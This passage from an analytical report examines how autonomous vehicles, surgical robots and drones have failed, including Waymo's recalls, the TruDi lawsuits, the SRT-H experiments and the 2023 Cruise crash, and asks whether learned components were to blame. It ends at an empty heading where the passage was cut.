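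NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. If the total includes the 12 cited incidents that Waymo reported for the period before that date, at least 13 must have happened after it.

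The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, while the later incidents could have happened over almost a year. If there were 12 incidents in the first period and 13 in the second, the number per school week would have fallen by more than two-thirds. But Waymo told NHTSA that it had remedied the defect, and a lower rate would not be enough if the remaining incidents had the same cause. If they had different causes, such as wrong answers from remote agents, the original recall may have been too narrow.

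Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations covers nearly five months of school term, excluding the summer holiday, and is the best public evidence that the cars have improved. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it and somebody pursues it, so some violations may have gone uncited.

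#### The comparison with human drivers

In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also says he is confident that the company's cars behave better around school buses than people do, and notes that none of the incidents involved a collision. School transport officials estimate from surveys that drivers illegally pass US school buses 42 million times a year, and people drive the vast majority of the vehicles that pass Austin's buses.

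By a rough calculation, Waymo's cars commit fewer violations per mile than human drivers, but the calculation is biased in Waymo's favor. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, which works out to about one violation every 80,000 miles. Waymo's cars drove about 34 million miles between mid-September 2025 and mid-January 2026, and the districts in Austin and Atlanta reported some 30 violations, or about one every 1.1 million miles. The bias arises because the violations come from only two districts, while the miles come from every city where Waymo's cars drove. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but no figure is public.

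Waymo also told an Austin television station, in a statement that Koopman reproduces, that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure how often the cars illegally pass stopped school buses, which can expose children to a danger the law is meant to remove even if no one is hit. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

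### Flood water and closed freeways

A planner can choose badly even when the decision doesn't depend on what other road users do. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo describes this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects such water.

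Waymo does not explain why the software preferred slowing to stopping. The limitation to faster roads suggests a trade-off, because a car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind. In a planner that weighs costs, the car should stop if

chance that the water is too deep × cost of driving into deep water > cost of stopping.

If engineers set a penalty of 100 for entering deep water and 5 for stopping, the car stops once the chance of deep water exceeds 5%. If they set the penalty for stopping at 30 on faster roads, the car keeps going until the chance exceeds 30%. These figures are invented, but they show how a car could drive into a flood because its engineers were reasonably concerned about rear-end collisions. Slowing down instead of stopping is adequate for a puddle, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control.

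The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The software had probably never had an adequate requirement for flooded roads with higher speed limits. Waymo dates the affected systems back to March 2022, so this was not a regression like the school bus fault.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This worked quickly, but protected the cars only where the company could foresee a flood. When Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

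The freeway incidents began in the same month. In Phoenix, one Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

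Because the cars in a fleet run the same software, repeated entries are to be expected, such as the five in one day and seven in another. If one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too, much as two Amazon drones flew into the same crane. An operator can limit the damage by blocking a route for the whole fleet as soon as one car goes wrong there.

Waymo states that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. It does not say whether recognition or ranking failed in the Bay Area, or which other hazards the cars there may have been avoiding. The software may have rated stopping or changing lanes suddenly on a freeway as more dangerous than driving between the cones.

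Waymo addressed both explanations by improving the recognition of construction zones and raising their priority over other hazards. The cars now also slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, which gives some protection when recognition is uncertain. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

### Avride's lane changes

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber, on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, many of them in Dallas and some in Austin. According to The Machine Record, Avride's cars had changed lanes into or in front of other vehicles, failed to slow for slow or stopped ones, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash caused a minor injury. The crashes happened even though every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

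NHTSA thought the driving might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Assertiveness can come from either prediction or planning. A car merging into dense traffic has to rely on another driver making room. If its software overestimates the chance that the driver behind will brake, the car will cut in too early. Even with perfect predictions, it will cut in too early if its planner sets too low a penalty for making other drivers brake.

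In August 2026 Avride recalled the software of 223 vehicles because it could make them change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. This matches NHTSA's complaint about lane changes. The recall description does not mention stationary objects or the failure to slow down, and it is not public whether the update dealt with those too. Avride said its incidents per mile had steadily fallen, but outsiders would need the mileage to check this.

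### Which step failed, and whether it was learned

The table sorts the cases by the step that went wrong. "Possibly" marks explanations that fit the public record but that neither the company nor an investigator has confirmed.

| Case | Object or signal missed | Movement or intention mispredicted | Response wrongly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | No | Yes | No sign of it |
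| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Front section hidden | Yes | No sign of it |
| Waymo, Atlanta school bus, September 2025 | Yes, by Waymo's account | Possibly | Possibly |
| Waymo, school buses in the recall, autumn 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, 12 January 2026 | Possibly; the car queried the signals | No sign of it | No sign of it; the car drove on after a remote agent's wrong answer |
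| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Waymo, Phoenix freeway, April 2026 | Yes | No sign of it | Possibly |
| Waymo, Bay Area freeway, May 2026 | Possibly | No sign of it | Possibly |
| Avride, lane changes and other crashes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The school bus incidents in the recall are the only cases with both a confirmed misprediction and a confirmed ranking error. The cars would have stayed stopped with either the old predictions or the new ranking.

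It is much harder to tell which of these failures involved a learned component. In its recall reports on the school buses, the flood and the construction zones, Waymo did not state whether the faulty part was learned, and it left the field for the cause blank in all three. Because Waymo forecasts other road users' behaviour with a learned model, the August 2025 change to prediction probably involved a learned model, but it could have been a change to hand-written code that interprets a model's output. The rule about priority vehicles could be hand-written, learned, or a mixture.

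The twelve questions in NHTSA's December letter to Waymo cover software versions, design changes, test results and how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses. NHTSA did not ask directly which parts of the software are learned or request training data, although it did request training data from Tesla in its inquiry into poor visibility. Waymo's answers may identify the learned parts anyway, since NHTSA asked for a detailed description of every relevant modification.

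The distinction affects how engineers look for similar faults. If a programmer changed a written rule about buses, colleagues can read the change and search for other code that depends on the rule. If Waymo instead retrained a network, its predictions may have shifted slightly for every kind of road user, and engineers could not find the shift by reading the code. They would have to run the old and new versions on recorded encounters and compare what the car does.

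## Surgical robots: moving instruments and locating them in the body

The surgeon normally does the predicting and planning, so surgical robots have little opportunity to make the kind of mistake Waymo's cars made around school buses. Most accident reports concern broken instruments, electrical faults, human mistakes or, with systems that show where an instrument is inside the body, wrongly displayed positions. Few give any reason to suspect that a learned component was at fault.

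### Robots that a surgeon moves

For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues searched more than 2.9 million reports that the FDA's MAUDE database received between 2000 and 2013. They selected reports on surgical robots by device and manufacturer name and removed duplicates, which left 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period.

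The important information was in free text, so the researchers wrote a program to extract it. The program searched for terms from dictionaries of injuries, operations, instruments and malfunctions, and applied grammatical rules, including one for negation, so that "no injury" would not count as an injury. They reviewed the results by hand. They found 160 events in which a patient was hurt but the reporter had not filed the event as an injury.

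The table shows the types of malfunction. One report can appear in several rows.

| Malfunction | Reports | Filed as injuries | Filed as deaths | Team switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Electrical arcing, or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 8.6% |
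| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 61.6% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 52.7% |
| Other, such as damaged cables and power supplies | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 1.2% |

The malfunctions that most often stopped the robotic operation differed from those that most often hurt patients. A system error means that the robot's safety checks have found a fault it cannot clear by itself, so the team has to restart the robot or finish without it. Only 4% of system error reports were filed as injuries, compared with 17% of arcing reports. Arcing is more dangerous because a spark from a damaged instrument can burn tissue before anyone notices.

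Some of the reports classed as "unintended operation" describe movements that the surgeon did not command, but the category also includes instruments that the robot failed to recognise or that did not work. The paper's abstract gives the category's share as 8.6% of all reports, whereas the counts in the table work out at 10.1%. The 8.6% is probably a slip, since it matches the share of these events in which the team switched to another technique.

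Only five of the 144 death reports fall into any of the malfunction categories, whereas 254 of the 410 injury reports involved a device malfunction. The researchers also read 86 death reports from before 2013 and found that the reporters had attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 gave no usable cause. Manufacturers and distributors, which have an interest in how a death is explained, filed about 98% of all the reports.

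Blaming an accident on a single cause is often too simple. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot went into an error state from which it could not recover. The surgeon carried on by moving the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long, the gas that held the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame a combination of the failed part, poor training and troubleshooting, and possibly the surgeon's decision.

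#### Differences between specialties

Death rates varied widely with the kind of surgery. For 2007 to 2013, Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Teams in the first group also abandoned the robot about three times as often, at 89.7 per 100,000 operations compared with 29.2. Injury rates were closer, at 91.0 and 71.5 per 100,000, and the difference could be due to chance.

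The pattern fits riskier operations better than a faulty robot, because a robot that was much less reliable in the chest should have caused more injuries as well as more deaths. The researchers also point to surgeons' lack of practice with the robot in these fields. The rates are rough because Intuitive did not publish the number of heart, chest, head and neck operations. The researchers assumed that these were all the operations left after subtracting the other specialties.

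#### Changes over time

Reported events rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, but injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. Alemzadeh and colleagues think part of the rise came from a 2012 change in Intuitive's reporting practices, mostly for broken instrument cables. The 2025 jump in reports may have a similar explanation, as suggested earlier.

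MAUDE also misses many malfunctions. Hospitals that counted their own malfunctions found them in 3% of operations on average, about six times the rate in MAUDE.

In a more recent count, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, for an estimated 15.9 million operations. For every 100,000 operations there were 55.2 reported injuries, 3.1 deaths and 21.8 switches to another technique.

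These rates are lower than those in the earlier study, but they do not show that the robots have become safer. The 15.9 million operations appear to be a worldwide total, whereas Alemzadeh and colleagues counted only US operations. MAUDE is a US database and probably misses a larger share of events abroad, so including foreign operations would lower the rate even if the operations themselves had not changed.

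Hsieh and Huang also compared two current designs. The da Vinci SP passes all its instruments through a single small opening, whereas the X and Xi use several. Per operation, injuries were reported 29.9 times as often with the SP as with the X and Xi, and deaths 6.2 times as often. Differences this large deserve an investigation, but surgeons use the SP for a different mix of operations, and it may have more reports because it is newer and more closely monitored. Hsieh and Huang want registries that follow patients from the operation onwards, which could be used to compare similar patients treated with each robot.

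The faults that Alemzadeh and colleagues list are mostly mechanical or electrical, and none of this is evidence of a failure in learned software. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 5* still lists the 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths they report as an AI incident, with Intuitive as the alleged developer of "an AI system". A count of AI harms that adds up entries in such a database will therefore include thousands of broken instruments.

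### Robots that guide spine and hip surgery

A spine robot has a harder positioning task than the da Vinci. A surgeon using a da Vinci sees the tissue through a camera and continuously corrects the instrument's position. With a spine robot, the surgeon plans the path of each screw on a scan, and the robot holds a guide so that the drill follows that path into the bone. Much of the bone is out of sight, so the surgeon relies on the system's calculations to place the screw.

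*Spine robots' hidden costs*, in Becker's Spine Review, summarises a study from the January 2026 issue of *The Spine Journal*. The study analysed FDA reports on two spine robots, 812 on the Mazor X and 534 on the Excelsius. Precision problems made up 66.4% of the reported complications. The surgical team abandoned the robot in 34.4% of cases, and the average delay was 58.1 minutes.

These percentages cover only operations that led to a report. They show what usually goes wrong when something does, but they do not mean that surgeons abandon the robot in a third of all spine operations. The pattern is different for hip robots. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in reports from 2017 to 2021, and 304 of them were hardware failures during the operation.

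A precision problem can occur when, for example, a drill slides off a sloping bone surface, a vertebra shifts after the scan, or the software matches the scan to the patient badly. The published percentages do not separate these causes or show whether any learned component contributed.

That question will matter more as makers add learned functions. UC San Diego Health (2026) announced a spine system that combines AI-driven planning, navigation and robotic screw placement, and quoted one of its surgeons saying the system significantly improves safety. The announcement is publicity, not a trial. *The spine device market's adoption problem* (Becker's Spine Review, 2026) reports that Medtronic's Stealth AXiS spine system received FDA clearance in February 2026, and that by April surgeons were using its "autopilot" navigation features on patients.

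### Matching a scan to the patient's body

A surgical navigation system tracks an instrument and shows the position of its tip on a scan taken before the operation. To do this, the system must match positions in the operating room to positions in the scan, a step called registration.

TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, tracks instruments with a magnetic field. According to the clearance documents that Innolitics republishes, a pad near the patient's head generates the field, which induces a current in a small sensor at the instrument's tip. The system calculates the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the patient's forehead lets the system compensate for head movement. To register the scan to the patient, the surgeon touches reference points on the patient's face with a probe, and the software matches them to the same points in the scan.

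If *p*ᵢ is a point that the surgeon touches and *q*ᵢ is the corresponding point in the scan, a standard method is to find the rotation *R* and shift *t* that minimise

Σ |*R* *p*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ|².

The system then measures the position *x* of an instrument's tip and draws the tip on the scan at *R* *x* + *t*. Any error in *R* or *t* displaces every instrument the system draws until someone repeats the registration.

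Suppose a surgeon touches one point on each cheek, 60 mm apart, and one cheek has swollen outwards by 2 mm since the scan. To simplify the geometry, consider only a flat slice through the head. The software fits both points by rotating the scan by 2/60 of a radian, or about 1.9 degrees, and shifting it by 1 mm. The effect of a rotation grows with distance. In a deep sinus 75 mm behind the cheeks, it moves the displayed tip sideways by

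75 mm × 2/60 = 2.5 mm.

With the 1 mm shift in depth, the total error where the surgeon is working is √(2.5² + 1²), or about 2.7 mm, compared with 2 mm on the skin. Thin bone separates one of the deepest sinuses from the carotid artery, which supplies the brain. An instrument touching that bone could appear on the screen to be 2.5 mm away from it.

The software could not detect this error from the two points. After the rotation, each lands within 0.02 mm of its counterpart in the scan, so the fit looks almost perfect. Real systems use more points, and averaging over them reduces independent errors. It does not remove a shared error, such as when swelling on one side of the face moves many points in the same direction. Surgeons therefore check the display by touching a landmark they can see. The check should be deep inside the nose if possible, because a rotation that causes a large error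 there may hardly show at the nostril.

TruDi's specification allows an error of 2 mm, measured as a root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. If the errors followed a bell curve and were equally likely in every direction, a system that only just met this specification would be off by more than 3 mm about 8% of the time. In testing, version 3 had an average error of 0.55 mm when engineers compared its tracking with a very accurate robot, and 1.2 mm when they simulated a whole procedure, including registration. The clearance relied on bench tests like these and included no data from patients.

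### The TruDi sinus navigation system

The TruDi navigation system is the best-known case of people blaming a learned component for injuries during surgery. The surgeon moves the instruments by hand, so TruDi is not a robot, but a robot that relies on navigation could make the same kind of positional error.

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. Reuters investigated the consequences in an article of 9 February 2026, republished in Vietnam by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). TruDi had been on the market for about three years before the change, with seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

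At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Most of the reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose, and in another a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

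#### The lawsuits and the companies' replies

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in June 2022, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. She alleges in her suit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Donna Fernihough had the same operation in May 2023, and she alleges that the AI made the system inaccurate or more prone to inaccuracy than it already was. The same surgeon performed both operations, so they are not independent tests of the system.

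Fernihough's suit also claims that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, ignored a warning from the surgeon, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, gave that warning. The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing what was measured. It might refer to how well a program's outlines of the sinuses on a scan overlap with an expert's, rather than to how accurately the system locates an instrument's tip.

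Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. The clearance document for version 2, also republished by Innolitics, lists Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer, which supports Acclarent's account of its role. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". It sees no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries.

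Most of the evidence that could settle the matter is not public, and some court documents are under a protective order. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the two sides in a suit over AI-guided surgery, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve a dispute about disclosing evidence.

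#### Why the report counts do not show that AI was the cause

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year, but as with other MAUDE counts, the number of operations is unknown. If use of the system grew ninefold, reports per operation did not rise. Publicity or a lawsuit can also prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

Acclarent said that the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chose. According to the clearance documents, magnetic tracking and registration locate the tip. If the software works as described, an error in the tip's displayed position is more likely to come from tracking or registration than from the machine learning. The machine learning could still mislead a surgeon by drawing a path too close to an artery or outlining the anatomy wrongly.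 The update that added the machine learning may also have changed other code.

Two recalls show that TruDi could give false positions for reasons that nobody has linked to AI. In November 2021, weeks after Acclarent publicised the new features, the company recalled 1,543 suction instruments that it had calibrated incorrectly. According to the notice reproduced by RegDataLab (2021), the error could lead to damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve, or to a leak of brain fluid. The reports describe much the same injuries.

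The other recall concerned software. In September 2023 Acclarent warned hospitals that TruDi could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and counts 141 affected systems. If the display had been right before the change, the change introduced the error. The remedy was another software version. The record does not mention AI or specify which part of the software had changed, so it does not establish whether a learned component was involved.

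Both recalls came after Acclarent added AI, so they may explain some of the extra reports. They do not obviously explain the strokes, because the lawsuits describe balloon operations and the recalls cover suction instruments and curettes. But a surgeon may use several instruments in one operation, and the public accounts do not list them all.

To show that the learned component was at fault, an investigator would need the recorded scan, the registration, the tracked positions and the software version from each operation. They could then replay the operation with the learned functions switched off and see whether the display changed. FDA reports contain none of these records. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and only about 8% of them mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Most reports about devices that use AI describe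 some other problem or are too vague to classify.

### Experimental robots that operate by themselves

Robots that carry out surgical steps without a surgeon operating the controls are still experimental for soft tissue. This tissue stretches, bleeds and moves when an instrument touches it, so a plan made from a scan soon goes out of date.

In an early demonstration, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched together the cut ends of intestine in live pigs. According to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, it outperformed surgeons on a range of tasks in carefully controlled conditions. In later tests on live animals, it placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. The rest needed further attempts, each of which can put another needle hole in the bowel.

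STAR's developers wrote much of its decision-making by hand. STAR followed a sequence of states designed by engineers and planned its stitches with a geometric model, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It also needed a special camera and fluorescent markers on the tissue. If STAR misplaced a stitch, an engineer could check which state it was in and what the model had calculated.

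#### SRT-H and the gallbladder experiments

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H, relies on learned components for nearly everything. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to control a da Vinci robot during part of a gallbladder removal. The robot had to place clips on the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body and cut each between the clips, a task of 17 steps.

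SRT-H consists of two neural networks. Every three seconds, a planning network processes the last five images from the camera inside the body and produces a short written instruction for the next step, such as grabbing the gallbladder. It also checks whether the robot has made a mistake and, if so, produces a written correction, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera. The second network turns the instruction or correction, along with the camera images, into about two seconds of arm movement.

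The researchers trained both networks to imitate people operating the robot, using about 17 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains that the operators deliberately put the robot into bad positions, for example with a gripper that had missed its target, and then recorded how to recover. Recordings of good operations alone would contain no examples of what to do after a mistake.

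Recovery is essential in a long procedure. Suppose that a robot completes each step correctly 96% of the time and cannot correct itself. Its chance of completing all 17 is

0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50%.

If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, each step succeeds 99.6% of the time and its chance of completing all 17 steps rises to about 93%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the researchers focused on correcting errors instead of trying to eliminate them all.

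The researchers tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders it had not encountered before, and it completed every step on all eight without anyone having to correct it. People loaded new clips and changed its tools, which a nurse would normally do. SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but it moved the instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance.

ZME Science reports that SRT-H completed the steps "without error", but also that it corrected itself about six times per procedure, or nearly 50 times over the eight gallbladders. In the team's videos, the clip applier overshoots its target, a gripper misses the gallbladder, and the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once. Each time, the planning network issues a correction and the robot tries again.

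The planning network chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction only 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, 95% accuracy means about five wrong judgements in five minutes. The robot could tolerate these errors because it looked again three seconds later. It could not undo a cut through the wrong tube, so its accuracy just before a cut matters much more than its average accuracy.

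Eight successes are also too few to rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. Surgeons in the US remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even a 1% failure rate would affect about 7,000 patients a year.

The gallbladders had also been removed from the animals, so breathing did not move the tissue and bleeding did not hide it. SRT-H still worked when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood, which it had not seen in training. But the dye only changed the colour of the image and did not keep flowing, as blood from a damaged artery would. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could take over at any time. Nobody needed to take over in the experiments, so the results do not show whether a supervisor would notice a mistake soon enough.

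If SRT-H had cut the wrong tube, a learned component would very probably have been responsible. That cannot be said of any of the reported injuries from commercial robots. Investigators would at least have a record of the written instructions, which would show whether the planning network had chosen the wrong step or the movement network had carried out the right step badly.

#### Work since 2025

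Much of the newer research aims to reduce the amount of recorded surgery needed for training. SRT-H needed 17 hours of recordings for one part of one operation. *SurgVIL* (2026) trains robots on openly available videos of operations, which are plentiful but normally don't record the commands that moved the instruments. *Surgical WAM* (2026) also aims to train robots with fewer demonstrations.

Other groups are training robots to assist a surgeon instead of replacing one. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several general-purpose learned controllers at suture following, in which an assistant holds the thread while the surgeon sews, and concluded that this kind of help is feasible. Dropping the thread usually delays the surgeon by only a few seconds, so the task is a safer way to measure how often a learned controller fails.

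*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, published in September 2026, describes a robot that lifts the liver and holds tissue during a simulated gallbladder removal. One surgeon worked in turn with the robot and with human assistants of three levels of experience. Using the same surgeon makes the comparison fairer, but the tests used a physical model of the abdomen, so there was no bleeding and no risk of injuring a patient by pulling too hard.

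## What the machine does after something has gone wrong

For a fallback to work, a machine has to detect that something is wrong, assess the situation, choose a safe state, reach it, and request help if necessary. The early steps often rely on the same sensors and software that have just failed.

SAE calls a car's safe state a minimal risk condition, meaning that the car has come to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be objectively minimal. Another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a fast lane. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a surgical instrument that freezes may be gripping a blood vessel.

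Designers therefore plan several kinds of stop. Cruise, for example, ranked faults in five levels. At the first and mildest level, the car finished its shift. At the second, it completed its trip and returned to the depot. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, a backup system slowed the car gradually and steered it out of places such as junctions. At the fifth, the car stopped quickly in its lane. A ranking like this helps only if the car has assessed its situation correctly.

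### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators. The table combines Exponent's timeline with details that Koopman took from Exponent's graphs.

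| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian starts to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the next one |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
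| 0 | 18.6 | It hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest |

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because its prediction software, a deep-learning model according to Exponent, correctly forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But the planner checked only whether she or the Nissan would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they would collide with each other.

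Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. No system reacts instantly, so the car would have had to respond to the Nissan hitting her, about two seconds earlier. Exponent doubted that even this would have been enough, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. It also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to brake.

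#### Why the car moved again

The second movement is harder to excuse. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The car determined where it had been hit from the tracked position of the nearest object just before impact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but for this side collision it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

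The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then moved, although it was already in the outermost lane. It moved because its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly.

Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. One of them later described seeing her on the bonnet and hearing bumps. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and the wheels turned unevenly. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

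Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so the requirements were inadequate. It is not known whether a learned component got the pedestrian's position wrong, because Exponent's public report is heavily redacted where it describes perception and collision detection.

Koopman argues that after a collision like this a car should wait briefly for remote staff to assess the scene. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move out of the way quickly because the city had criticised them for blocking traffic. Waiting would have blocked traffic for longer, but delaying other drivers by a minute matters little when somebody may be under the car.

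#### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. In meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise staff tried to play a 45-second video of the whole event and waited for questions, without mentioning the dragging themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody asked about the dragging. It came up only in a later meeting with the city's transport, police and fire departments, where the video played properly.

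Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead the regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine.

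The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles, with new software that it said would have kept the car stationary. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved its technical work into driver assistance.

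### A drone that landed and took off again

On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested the emergency landing of its MK30 drone at Pendleton, Oregon. Staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area. As the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended as intended, but struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned ascent, began to oscillate and crashed. Nobody was hurt.

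The National Transportation Safety Board's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. The drone's move away from one hazard had brought it down onto another. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident.

The NTSB's account does not explain the second ascent or establish whether a learned component was involved. The software may not have registered that the drone had landed, which would be the reverse of the error two months earlier, when two MK30s cut their motors in mid-air. This is a guess, and damage from the cart could also explain the ascent.

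### The San Francisco power cut

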